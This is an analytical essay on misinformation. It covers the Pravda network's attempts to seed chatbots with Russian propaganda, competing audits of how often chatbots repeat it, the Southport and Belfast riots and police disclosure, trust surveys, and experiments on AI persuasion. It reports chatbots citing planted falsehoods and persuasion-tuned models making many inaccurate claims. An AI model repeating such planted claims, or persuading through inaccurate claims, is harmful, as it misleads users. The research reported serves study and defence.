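The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators. ("Pravda" is Russian for "truth", and the network is separate from the older site Pravda.ru.) It began in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed it in February 2024 and traced it to a web company in Crimea.

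The sites publish a huge number of articles but have few readers. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) cites an estimate of 3.6 million articles a year. One of the English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month, and the network's channels on the messaging app Telegram averaged 43 followers. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the intended readers were probably machines. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", after the large language models behind chatbots.

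A web page can affect a chatbot in two ways. During training, a model learns to predict the text in a huge collection of documents, and it may then tend to repeat a claim that appears there often enough. This effect can last as long as the model is in use. The chatbot may also search the web when a user asks about recent events, and write its answer from the pages the search returns that day.

People use "grooming" both for attempts to influence a chatbot's training data and for attempts to influence its search results, which has confused the debate. The best evidence concerns search. One chatbot in NewsGuard's March 2025 audit cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. That left little time for the article to enter the model's training data, so the chatbot almost certainly found it online.

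### Two audits and two very different rates

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims from the Pravda network. It asked about each claim as a neutral user, as someone who assumed the claim was true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the falsehood, 48% debunked it, and 18% did neither. In 56 answers, or about one in eight, the chatbot linked to Pravda articles making false claims.

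Six weeks later, a second team got a much lower figure. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked from Manchester and Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 of these, or 5%, supported the false claim, compared with one in three in the first audit.

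Much of the gap comes from what the auditors asked and how they scored the answers. In a third of its prompts, NewsGuard posed as a propagandist, and some of these included instructions for getting round the chatbots' safeguards. If chatbots had failed on 70% of those prompts and on 15% of the others, the overall rate would still have been 33%. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, which makes its rate hard to reproduce.

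The wording of the question also matters. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots repeated the story as fact. Ukraine's president had not banned Donald Trump's social network, so a chatbot that answered the "why" was explaining something that did not happen. The later study asked whether he had banned it, and Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues' *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), an appendix to the study, records no answers citing a Pravda site. By April, though, search results may also have contained more corrections, including NewsGuard's own.

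NewsGuard also got false answers to a neutral question, so leading questions don't fully explain the errors. When it asked whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten chatbots said yes, based on a staged video.

### Grooming or gaps in coverage

Alyukov and colleagues tested two explanations for why chatbots cited Pravda. Either the network had successfully groomed the chatbots, or they had run into a "data void", a topic on which reliable sources have published so little that a search returns mostly poor ones. The researchers reasoned that successful grooming would affect all kinds of questions, while data voids would affect only obscure ones. The table gives their results, with percentages calculated from the study's design.

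| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| 3 on broad claims that major media had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| 5 taken from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| 5 on details found in Pravda stories but too obscure for anyone to have debunked | 160 | 20 (13%) |

This pattern favours the data-void explanation, but the 416 answers are weaker evidence than their number implies because they came from only 13 questions. On three of the four chatbots, separate instances gave the same verdict about 96% of the time, so repeating a question added little information. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, which suggests that the quality of one product's search explains much of the result.

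The two explanations are also compatible. A network that publishes about 10,000 articles a day will fill many voids without choosing them. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies everything, including stories that Western media cover thoroughly. But copying everything takes very little effort, so its operators don't need to choose topics. The study gives good grounds for thinking that Pravda rarely gets its version accepted where reliable reports exist. It offers less evidence about whether the network benefits, on purpose or by luck, where such reports are missing.

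To test for grooming through training, researchers would need to compare two models that differ only in whether their training data included Pravda pages, with web search switched off. That is expensive, but models trained without Pravda pages may soon be easier to find. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed Pravda and other sites under EU sanctions from its training data, which they believed nobody had done before.

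Neither audit measures how many people receive false answers, because nobody outside the companies knows how often users ask such questions. Suppose a chatbot answers a billion questions a day, one in a million concerns a claim that only Pravda covers, and 5% of those answers are false. Then about 50 people a day would receive a false answer. If one question in a thousand were of that kind, the number would be 50,000. Alyukov and colleagues ask AI companies to publish aggregated figures on how people use chatbots, which would show the scale of the problem far better than another audit.

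### Later tests

An informal check in November 2025 found that ChatGPT and Copilot now rejected NewsGuard's questions about Truth Social and the burning effigy (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2025). Those two stories had been in the news for months as examples of chatbot errors, so the improvement may not extend to new falsehoods.

In July 2026, Demos published a larger test using a different Russian source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation looks like a human rights group, but it was founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force, and is under EU and US sanctions. Researchers put 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles to five models in English, French and German (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*). Some claims were grotesque, such as one that Ukraine was processing dead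 soldiers into meat products.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues | Demos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2025 | April 2025 | July 2026 |
| Models or chatbots | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Material | 15 claims, each asked in 3 ways | 13 questions | 50 claims in 3 languages |
| Answers that helped the falsehood | 34% | 5% | 17% |
| Answers that rejected it | 48% | not counted separately | 52% |

In another 31% of answers in the Demos test, the model discussed the topic without mentioning that the foundation was under sanctions. Such an answer might contain nothing false and still leave a reader thinking that a human rights group had investigated the matter.

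The three rates do not show a trend, because each team used its own claims and its own definition of failure. The Demos test also does not describe the best chatbots of late 2026, since it included small or older models such as GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI replied that its model had since been retired and had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral, a French AI company, drew a similar distinction between its raw models and its finished products. These are fair points about the companies' own products, but other firms build cheap models like these into their services, and their customers may not know which model they are using.

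Hannah Perry, who directs digital policy at Demos, attributes the foundation's visibility to hundreds of small technical details that make its pages look legitimate to machines. A legal industry already does something similar for brands through "generative engine optimisation", which means designing web content so that chatbots will pick it up. Carl Miller, who co-founded the Demos unit behind the research, is concerned that states could adopt the industry's methods, though he does not accuse its companies of working for states.

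Blocking known propaganda sites helps, but NewsGuard warns that the Pravda network keeps adding new addresses and that its stories also appear elsewhere. Respectable sites can pass them on too. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found references to Pravda on Wikipedia, which both people and chatbots consult. A Wikipedia citation does for a Pravda page roughly what PeaceVoice did for Hoskins. If data voids are the main problem, reliable publishers could also fill them, but this would take reporters' time, and debunking an obscure rumour might give it its first real audience.

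### Chatbots as editors

A search engine shows a list of pages, so a user can notice that one comes from a national broadcaster and another from an unfamiliar site. A chatbot picks the pages and blends them into a single answer in a single tone. Like an editor, it takes over much of the work of acquiring information and part of the work of assessing it, but for vastly more people. If it relies on a bad page, everyone who asks the same question may get the same error, as when the jury's shared source was corrupted in the earlier example.

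Chatbots often answer questions about the news badly even when no one is trying to manipulate them. In a study published in October 2025 by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was the most common fault, and 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions. Another fault was accuracy, with major errors in 20% of answers. The broadcasters have a stake in the result because chatbots compete with them for readers, but they are well placed to notice when an answer misreports their own stories.

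The 45% figure covers any serious flaw in answers to ordinary news questions, while the 5% from Alyukov and colleagues covers only agreement with a particular set of Russian falsehoods, so the two are compatible. Together they suggest that a typical user in 2025 was much more likely to encounter a serious flaw than planted propaganda.

Measuring how well a chatbot selects sources is harder than counting its errors. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) uses a "credibility rate", the number of cited websites with a positive reliability rating divided by the number with any rating. A chatbot that cites nine reliable sites and one Pravda page scores 90%. If the answer's only false sentence came from the Pravda page, that score would be misleading, so an auditor also needs to check which source supports which sentence.

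In 2026 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested chatbots and found that they resisted false claims about elections but mostly failed to recognise AI-made media. One likely reason is that chatbots can find published corrections of popular falsehoods about voting, but a new fake video has none. A voter who has seen a chatbot correct several rumours may then trust it to judge a video, which it does far less reliably. Provenance records could help with some files, but most genuine files still have none.

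Some researchers expect AI systems to go beyond answering questions. A 2026 proposal uses the term "epistemic AI agents" for systems that pursue knowledge on their own initiative and shape what a society knows. Under the proposal, these agents should be competent, make claims that people can check and refute, and behave as a good inquirer would, for instance by admitting uncertainty. It also calls for provenance systems and for protected spaces where people keep practising the skills of finding things out for themselves. The risks it names are that people will lose those skills and that shared knowledge will drift away from human standards of evidence.

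The requirement that people can check an agent's claims is the easiest to apply to the audits. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, 34 answers cited Pravda sites, and 30 of those did not use them to support the false claim. But only one of the 30 identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented the network as one side among conflicting reports. A user could open every link in such an answer without learning that a site was a source of disinformation. To meet the proposal's standard, the chatbot would have to tell her who runs the site, and its developers would have to keep that information accurate as new sites appear.

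## The Southport riots of 2024 and trust in institutions

A gap in reliable information can also open within minutes of a shocking crime, when the police have said almost nothing. On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls, Bebe King, Elsie Dot Stancombe and Alice da Silva Aguiar, at a children's dance class in Southport, a seaside town near Liverpool. By that evening, people online had given the killer a false name, religion and immigration status. Riots followed in many English towns and in parts of Northern Ireland.

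Seger treats Southport as a clear case of an information vacuum. On this account, officials were slow to report an isolated act of violence, so speculation and falsehoods spread instead. The order of events supports part of this account but casts doubt on the rest.

### The first ten days

| When | What officials had made public | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 29 July, shortly before noon | Nothing | The attack |
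| Monday, late afternoon | Police had detained a male and seized a knife | Posts on X gave a false name and said he was an asylum seeker who had come by boat |
| Monday evening | The suspect was 17, lived in Lancashire and was born in Cardiff | A news-like website, Channel3Now, had repeated the false name |
| Tuesday 30 July, daytime | The name going round online was wrong | Thousands of accounts were repeating it |
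| Tuesday evening | Nothing new | A crowd in Southport attacked police and a mosque |
| Thursday 1 August | The suspect's real name | Disorder had already reached London and Hartlepool |
| 2 to 5 August | Little new about the suspect | The worst of the riots, including an attempt to burn a hotel housing asylum seekers near Rotherham |

The police could not say everything they knew. After an arrest, the Contempt of Court Act 1981 forbids publishing material that creates a substantial risk of seriously prejudicing the case. The suspect was also under 18, and courts can forbid people to identify a child defendant. On the Thursday, a judge in Liverpool let the media name Axel Rudakubana, six days before his eighteenth birthday, partly because continued secrecy would have helped people spread misinformation.

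These rules let the police call a particular rumour false, which they did on Tuesday, but they were unsure how much further they could go. Serena Kennedy, then chief constable of Merseyside, later told MPs that she had wanted to say the suspect came from a Christian family, but that local prosecutors had advised against it. The statement that he was born in Cardiff was true, but it did not address whether he was a Muslim, which many people were asking.

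The lack of information about the suspect explains why the false story met so little resistance on Monday afternoon, but it explains less of what came later. It had been public for a day that he was born in Britain when the first riot began, and his name had been public for three days when rioters attacked the hotel near Rotherham. Newsday's *What to know about the stabbing that set off fiery riots* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, notes that the protests were mostly aimed at migrants and Muslims even after the police had said where the suspect was born.

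### Who spread the false name

Many of the people who passed on the false name did not mean to mislead anyone. One of the first to post it, a businesswoman in Cheshire, said she had copied it from somebody else, and her post included the words "if this is true". Police arrested her and later dropped the case. Channel3Now apologised for its article. Reporters who traced people connected with the site found what looked like a business that made money from clicks, though some commentators had suspected a Russian operation.

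Anti-immigration influencers with large followings had a clearer purpose. They used the story to call people onto the streets, and some continued after the police had corrected it. Such an influencer may believe the rumour. He becomes an adversary when he keeps using it despite having good reason to think it false, but outsiders cannot tell exactly when that happens.

The platforms' own software also spread the name. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that tracks extremism, counted more than 30,000 mentions on X from over 18,000 accounts by 3 p.m. on Tuesday. It also found that X was showing the name as a trending topic and that TikTok was suggesting it to people who searched for news of Southport. Such features respond to a sudden rise in interest in a phrase, whether people are typing it because they believe the rumour or because they are trying to debunk it, so some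 of those who corrected the rumour probably helped to keep the name trending. The count of mentions also does not separate these two groups, which makes it a weak measure of how many people believed the rumour.

English law distinguishes between adversaries and blunderers. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to send a message that the sender knows is false and intends to cause real harm. This protects people who repeat a rumour in good faith, but also leaves most of the messages in a case like Southport outside the criminal law.

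### Online causes and local ones

The police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, has given the fullest official account of why people rioted. Its report, *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder*, found no conclusive evidence that any particular group or network had planned and coordinated the disorder. Most participants lived locally. The people who incited them were mainly disaffected individuals, influencers or groups rather than organised extremists. The speed and volume of online content helped the disorder spread.

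Inspectors attributed the riots mainly to social deprivation, austerity and the economic downturn, political decisions on migration and asylum, and falling confidence in the police, according to a summary in *Norfolk’s Police and Crime Commissioner (PCC) response to inspections* (Norfolk PCC, 2025). In *Southport riot report undermines far-right narrative*, written for the Free Speech Union, a campaign group, Attenborough (2025) used these findings to argue against blaming online misinformation and warned that the inspectors' report could lead to a crackdown on speech.

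Each set of causes leaves something unexplained. Deprivation and austerity had lasted for years, so they do not explain why the riots began on 30 July rather than in May. Anyone with a phone could see the false name, so it does not explain why Hartlepool and Rotherham had serious disorder while Norfolk, which only had to lend officers to other forces, had none. Plausibly, the killings and the rumour determined when the riots began, and local conditions and networks did much to determine where. Nobody has measured how much smaller the riots would have been without the rumour, and doing so would be hard because the killings themselves had enraged people.

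The inspectors' evidence is good on how the police performed but weaker on what rioters had read or believed. They interviewed more than 330 people from across the police service and drew the rest of their material from documents, police data and media reports. Most rioters were local, but that doesn't rule out an online cause, since local people could have read false posts before joining in.

National police assessments had graded the threat of disorder as "low". The inspectorate concluded that this grading was wrong and affected how quickly forces mobilised. Several teams collected intelligence on disorder, each with its own priorities and terminology. One senior intelligence officer told inspectors that the service "wrote the manual as it happened". In terms of the four stages, the police failed both to assess what was already visible and to distribute what they knew.

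### New rules for the police

The inspectorate urged forces to publish accurate information where it was missing, and to keep repeating and updating it as the facts changed. It gave this advice because the police had no power to take illegal posts down and could only counter them with information of their own. The Online Safety Act did not give that power to the police or to Ofcom, the communications regulator.

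The rules changed further after another case in the summer of 2025. Critics accused the authorities of hiding the identities of two men, reported to be Afghan asylum seekers, whom prosecutors had charged over the alleged rape of a 12-year-old in Warwickshire. The BBC's *Police told they can reveal suspects' ethnicity in high-profile cases* reports that new guidance followed in August. The College of Policing's *Forces encouraged to disclose ethnicity and nationality in specific cases* says the guidance encouraged forces to consider giving a suspect's ethnicity and nationality when the suspect is charged. Disclosure at that stage would have come too late for Southport, where the false name spread three days before prosecutors charged anyone.

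Permanent guidance replaced the interim version in February 2026. The College of Policing's *New guidance to provide consistency in information given by police* sets out what information all 43 forces in England and Wales can release at different stages of an investigation. Forces should also challenge false information that may affect public safety or the pursuit of justice. They will not routinely confirm ethnicity or nationality, but may do so in high-profile incidents if it serves a "legitimate policing purpose". Confirming immigration status remains a matter for the Home Office.

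Rules for platforms have changed less. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025) concluded that the Online Safety Act would have made little difference to the misleading content of summer 2024 even if it had been fully in force. The Act mostly requires companies to deal with illegal material, and a false statement about a suspect's religion is usually legal. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026), a law firm briefing, quotes the committee's description of the Act as "already out of date" and reports that MPs renewed their calls for reform in May 2026 while the government resisted. In June 2025, Ofcom proposed that platforms have crisis protocols, but its powers here also concern illegal content.

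The inspectors doubted that regulation would help much during an emergency, because a post can do harm almost immediately. In *Policing took action now others must step up*, the National Police Chiefs' Council objected that the inspectors' report had held only the police to account, and asked government, technology companies and civil society to share the work. Both points are fair. A chief constable can publish a fact within the hour but can't control whether TikTok suggests a false name to people who search.

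### Belfast, June 2026

If missing information causes riots, early disclosure should prevent them. At about 10.30 pm on Monday 8 June 2026, a man attacked Stephen Ogilvie with a kitchen knife in north Belfast, blinding him in one eye. The police in Northern Ireland, whom the College's guidance does not cover, were far more open than Merseyside Police had been. By the end of Tuesday they had said that the suspect was a 30-year-old Sudanese man with permission to stay in the United Kingdom, that they did not suspect terrorism, and that he was unknown to them and not in national security databases. The chief constable, Jon Boutcher, also described the suspect's route through Paris and Dublin and said which details he still had to confirm, according to ABC News' *Protests break out in Belfast after Sudanese suspect arrested in knife attack* (2026).

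Riots broke out that evening anyway. Masked men set fire to homes they believed belonged to immigrants. More than two dozen people lost their homes, and 12 police officers were injured. By Saturday the police had made 23 arrests (The Irish Times, *PSNI says number of arrests over disorder in Northern Ireland reaches 23*, 2026).

Falsehoods spread too, but the main facts of the story were public. Raymond (2026), in *Debunked*, traced a claim about a second suspect to an anti-immigration activist's livestream. Atkinson (2026), in *Falsehoods spread in aftermath of Belfast knife attack*, corrected a claim that the victim, a man in his forties, was a 15-year-old boy. Full Fact's *Footage of 2025 Ballymena fire falsely linked to recent Belfast riots* identified a video of a fire as coming from disorder in Ballymena the year before. None of these falsehoods seems to have been necessary for the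 violence. *The Belfast Riots* (2026), by HOPE not hate, a group that campaigns against the far right, describes networks that encouraged riots by circulating real footage of the attack.

The facts contradicted the rioters' story in Southport but partly fitted it in Belfast. Disclosure can correct a mistake about who did something, but not the inference that thousands of other people share the blame. The comparison shows that releasing accurate information promptly is not enough to prevent violence. Openness may still have helped in Belfast, since more rumours might have made the violence worse, and the second night's violence was smaller. A police force that defends disclosure only as a way of preventing riots will find it hard to justify after the next one. A better defence is that people are entitled to the facts and judge better with them.

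### When silence becomes evidence

The new practice has a side effect. Suppose that 20% of suspects in notorious attacks are foreign nationals, and that the police almost never disclose nationality, whoever the suspect is. The public then learns nothing from their silence, and a sensible person would still estimate a 20% chance that the suspect is a foreign national.

Now suppose that forces disclose selectively. They announce quickly that a suspect is British in 80% of the cases where he is, because this quashes a rumour, but they give a foreign nationality in only 40% of the cases where that is the truth, because they fear disorder. When the police say nothing, the probability that the suspect is foreign becomes

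(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 43%

These figures are invented to illustrate a real mechanism. In May 2025 a driver hit dozens of people at Liverpool Football Club's victory parade, and within hours Merseyside Police said they had arrested a white British man. This probably prevented much speculation, but it also led people to expect a quick announcement, so a slower one next time would look suspicious. Guidance that lets each force decide case by case makes the problem worse. If forces had to release the same facts at the same stage for every suspect, people could once again infer nothing about a suspect from police silence. The drawback of such a rule is that the public would hear about nationality mainly in the most horrifying cases, which are a poor guide to how migrants in general behave.

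In July 2024 the old practice still applied, so the silence of the first few hours was a reason to think that the police were not disclosing everything, but not that the suspect was an asylum seeker. The police did turn out to have disclosed only part of what they knew. In October 2024 prosecutors announced further charges, for producing the poison ricin and possessing an al-Qaeda training manual, based on material found in police searches of his home. Officials had a lawful reason to wait, but the public had been told very little for three months and only then learned that a lot had been left out.

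People also had grounds to doubt that the authorities had done their jobs. The public inquiry into the attack reported in April 2026, and its chair, Sir Adrian Fulford, concluded that the attack "could have been - and should have been - prevented" (Arrowsmith, 2026, *Southport Inquiry*). He described "catastrophic failures", according to *Southport Inquiry Phase 1 report finds “catastrophic” failures by multiple agencies* (Garden Court North, 2026), from barristers who represented survivors. Lancashire's chief constable accepted that there was "learning for all agencies" involved with the killer over many years, including the Lancashire force (Hatchett, 2026, *Statement from Chief Constable Sacha Hatchett, Lancashire Constabulary*).

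A person with calibrated trust could therefore have suspected that officials were holding something back and that some of them had missed warnings. But losing trust in the police was no reason to believe the name that Channel3Now gave for the killer, since the website's record was either unknown or far worse than that of the police.

The police can also trust the wrong person. In Southampton, officers responding to a caller's report of a racist assault found the student Henry Nowak dying from stab wounds. They believed his killer, Vickrum Digwa, who falsely claimed that Nowak had attacked him. They dismissed Nowak's pleas that he had been stabbed, and handcuffed him. When protesters clashed with police in June 2026, a week before the Belfast riots, they were angry about something that had really happened. The politician Nigel Farage alleged that it showed the police favour ethnic minorities,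 but that is a separate claim, which the government and police deny.

### What trust surveys measure

Other survey questions suggest less trust than Seger's figure of 43% of Britons who think the government is trustworthy. In the British Social Attitudes survey of 2023, 45% said they "almost never" trust governments of any party to put the nation's needs above their party's interests, and 58% said they "almost never" trust politicians to tell the truth in a tight corner. The same people answered both questions, so the difference between these two figures comes from the wording.

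Comparing trust in different institutions over time also helps show whether trust in institutions in general has collapsed. The Pew Research Center and Gallup have asked Americans the same questions for years.

| What respondents trust, and to do what | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government in Washington, to do what is right always or most of the time (Pew) | 16% | 22% | 17% |
| Mass media, to report the news fully, accurately and fairly (Gallup) | 32% | 31% | 28% |
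| Scientists, to act in the best interests of the public (Pew) | 73% | 76% | 77% |

The questions set different standards, so the directions of change can be compared across rows but the levels cannot. Trust in the government rose and then fell, trust in the media fell slightly, and confidence in scientists rose slightly, though some of these changes are small enough to be sampling error. In Britain, the Reuters Institute found that the share of people who thought they could trust most news most of the time fell from 51% in 2015 to 35% in 2025. These measures moved too differently to be grouped together as "trust in institutions".

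### Falsehoods or failures

According to Seger, gaps and falsehoods erode trust once a crisis begins. The writer and activist Cory Doctorow thinks the damage began much earlier. In *The actual epistemic crisis* (2026), he argues that AI fakes are only the latest attack on people's ability to know things, and that corporations had already captured the regulators everyone depends on.

Nobody can personally check the safety of food, steel joists, brakes and vaccines, so people have to rely on expert agencies. Doctorow argues that people can still judge whether an agency's procedures are honest, even when they cannot judge its science. Anyone can see whether a drug regulator is full of former drug company executives. He thinks many agencies now fail this test, and gives the opioid scandal as an example of the consequences. Scams work for a similar reason. People give their details to a fake bank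 on the phone because real banks have trained them to, by calling and demanding personal information in the same way.

This explains why a rumour about a cover-up sounds plausible before anyone has offered evidence for it, which the vacuum account does not. It also fits the inspectorate's finding that falling confidence in the police was a cause of the riots as well as a result. However, Doctorow's evidence is a list of scandals, many of them American, and such a list cannot show how much of the decline in trust the scandals caused. Regulatory capture also does not explain why someone who has lost faith in an agency should turn to a less reliable source. Doctorow, for example, distrusts both the drug companies and their regulators but still took the COVID vaccines.

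Both accounts can be true of the same event. Institutional failures make people ready to believe the worst, and falsehoods then direct their suspicion at a particular target, such as a mosque in Southport that had no connection with the crime. But Seger's account implies that spending on faster and clearer official communication should restore some trust, while Doctorow's implies that it will achieve little until institutions deserve more trust. On his account, restoring trust before then would leave people trusting agencies that are still failing them.

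Deception can also destroy trust in organizations that have done nothing wrong. Doctorow describes how Vladislav Surkov, once Vladimir Putin's media strategist, announced that he was secretly funding some of the groups that opposed Putin, without saying which. This put every genuine opposition group under suspicion. To clear themselves, they needed a way to prove where their money came from, because the fake groups could match their good conduct.

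## What experiments show about AI and belief

After a riot, nobody can tell how much a particular falsehood changed people's minds, because everyone involved also followed the news, talked to friends and had opinions beforehand. Experimenters can estimate a message's effect better by randomly choosing who receives it and comparing those people with others who didn't. Since 2024, they have tested chatbot conversations this way with tens of thousands of participants. The results show fairly clearly how a chatbot can affect someone who agrees to talk to it for ten minutes, but much less clearly how chatbots affect elections.

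### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Much of this research began with a hopeful result in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory, explained what made it convincing, and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then tried to argue them out of it over three rounds of messages. A control group chatted with the model about something unrelated.

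Costello and colleagues found that after people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot, their belief in it fell by about 20%, equivalent to a rating of 80 falling to 64. It was still lower two months later. The effect appeared even among people with entrenched beliefs, and they also became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories they had not discussed. Many psychologists had thought that such beliefs resist evidence because they meet emotional needs. The experiment suggests that earlier corrections often failed because they were too general. Someone who thinks explosives brought down the World Trade Center may be relying on one claim about the melting point of steel. The answer to that claim won't be in a leaflet about conspiracy theories, but a chatbot can give it at once.

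Most participants still believed their theory to some degree afterwards, and all of them had agreed to take part in a study. Later tests have mostly supported the finding. *Just the facts* varied the conversation in eight ways with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted under most of the changes. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended the finding to some of the oldest conspiracy theories. The second paper is not an independent replication, because all three researchers from the original study also worked on it.

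In January 2026 Costello and another group published the most important follow-up, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, which tested whether AI could also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. They recruited 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to argue either for it or against it. A version without safeguards raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the standard version did almost the same. But a second, corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief, and the model became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information.

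### Persuading people about politics

The largest experiments concern ordinary political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement, discussed it with a model for an average of nine minutes, and rated it again. On average, the chatbots moved opinion by 9.4 points out of 100 compared with a control group. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Among people contacted again a month after talking to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

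The team also tested the common fears that ever larger models will become irresistible and that AI will tailor its arguments to each person's weaknesses. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were only about 1.6 points more persuasive, and giving the model personal information about the participant added less than one point.

Training a model specifically to persuade made more difference. In the most effective method, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model trained on earlier conversations picked the one most likely to change the participant's mind. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, about the same as a version of GPT-4o. An adversary with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without relying on a large AI company or being limited by its safeguards.

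Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments on the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. In the election experiments, participants talked to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. Among about 2,300 Americans, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among about 3,600 participants in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around ten points. The effect was probably smaller in the United States because Americans had already heard so much about both candidates.

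These effects are larger than those usually found for video advertisements, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. But a person whose liking for Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 will still vote for Trump. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may not be the same in a real campaign.

### Chatbots against champion debaters

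Both studies compared chatbots with written messages, advertisements or nothing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with skilled human persuaders. The persuaders included 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

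Ordinary participants moved opinion by 4.7 points, canvassers by 6.9 and debaters by 8.3, while the AI moved it by about 13 or 14. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. These debaters improved only to 9.7 points, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Among people who had opposed the policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

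The AI also raised more money than canvassers from a fundraising firm. In a final experiment, each participant had a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI increased the average gift by 21p, while the canvassers increased it by 7p. The researchers detected neither effect when they offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later.

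Opinions faded too. The table compares the experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | Change straight afterwards | Change remaining later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy theories | 2,190 | Belief down about 20% | Still present after two months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), British policies | 76,977 | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect after a month |
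| Lin and colleagues, candidates in three countries | About 6,000 | 1.5 to 10 points | About a third after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), British policies | 2,782 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

The last row covers only the 2,782 of 4,055 participants who rated their opinions again later. In that group, the humans' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A single conversation with a very persuasive machine still has a small but real effect after most of a year. Nobody has tested whether the effects of weekly conversations would add up or whether people would get used to them.

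### Why a pile of facts works

In the 2025 experiments, the researchers gave the models eight sets of instructions. Some were to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values. The most persuasive set was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the instruction just to be as persuasive as possible. Across the sets, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

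Hackenburg and colleagues tested this more directly in the contest with the debaters. Debaters took about a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and lost its lead over the coached debaters. This does not prove that the lead came from the claims themselves, since the AI's messages were also shorter and slower, but participants' ratings also suggest that the claims mattered. Participants thought the slower AI had weaker arguments and taught them less, while their ratings of how enjoyable and understanding it was fell only about half as much.

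Models asked for more facts got a larger share of them wrong. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under other instructions, but only 62% of the time when told to concentrate on information. The chatbot configuration that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be the most persuasive made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average configuration made 5.6, of which 16% were inaccurate. Someone talking to the most persuasive chatbot would therefore hear about 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, compared with about 5 and 1 from the average chatbot.

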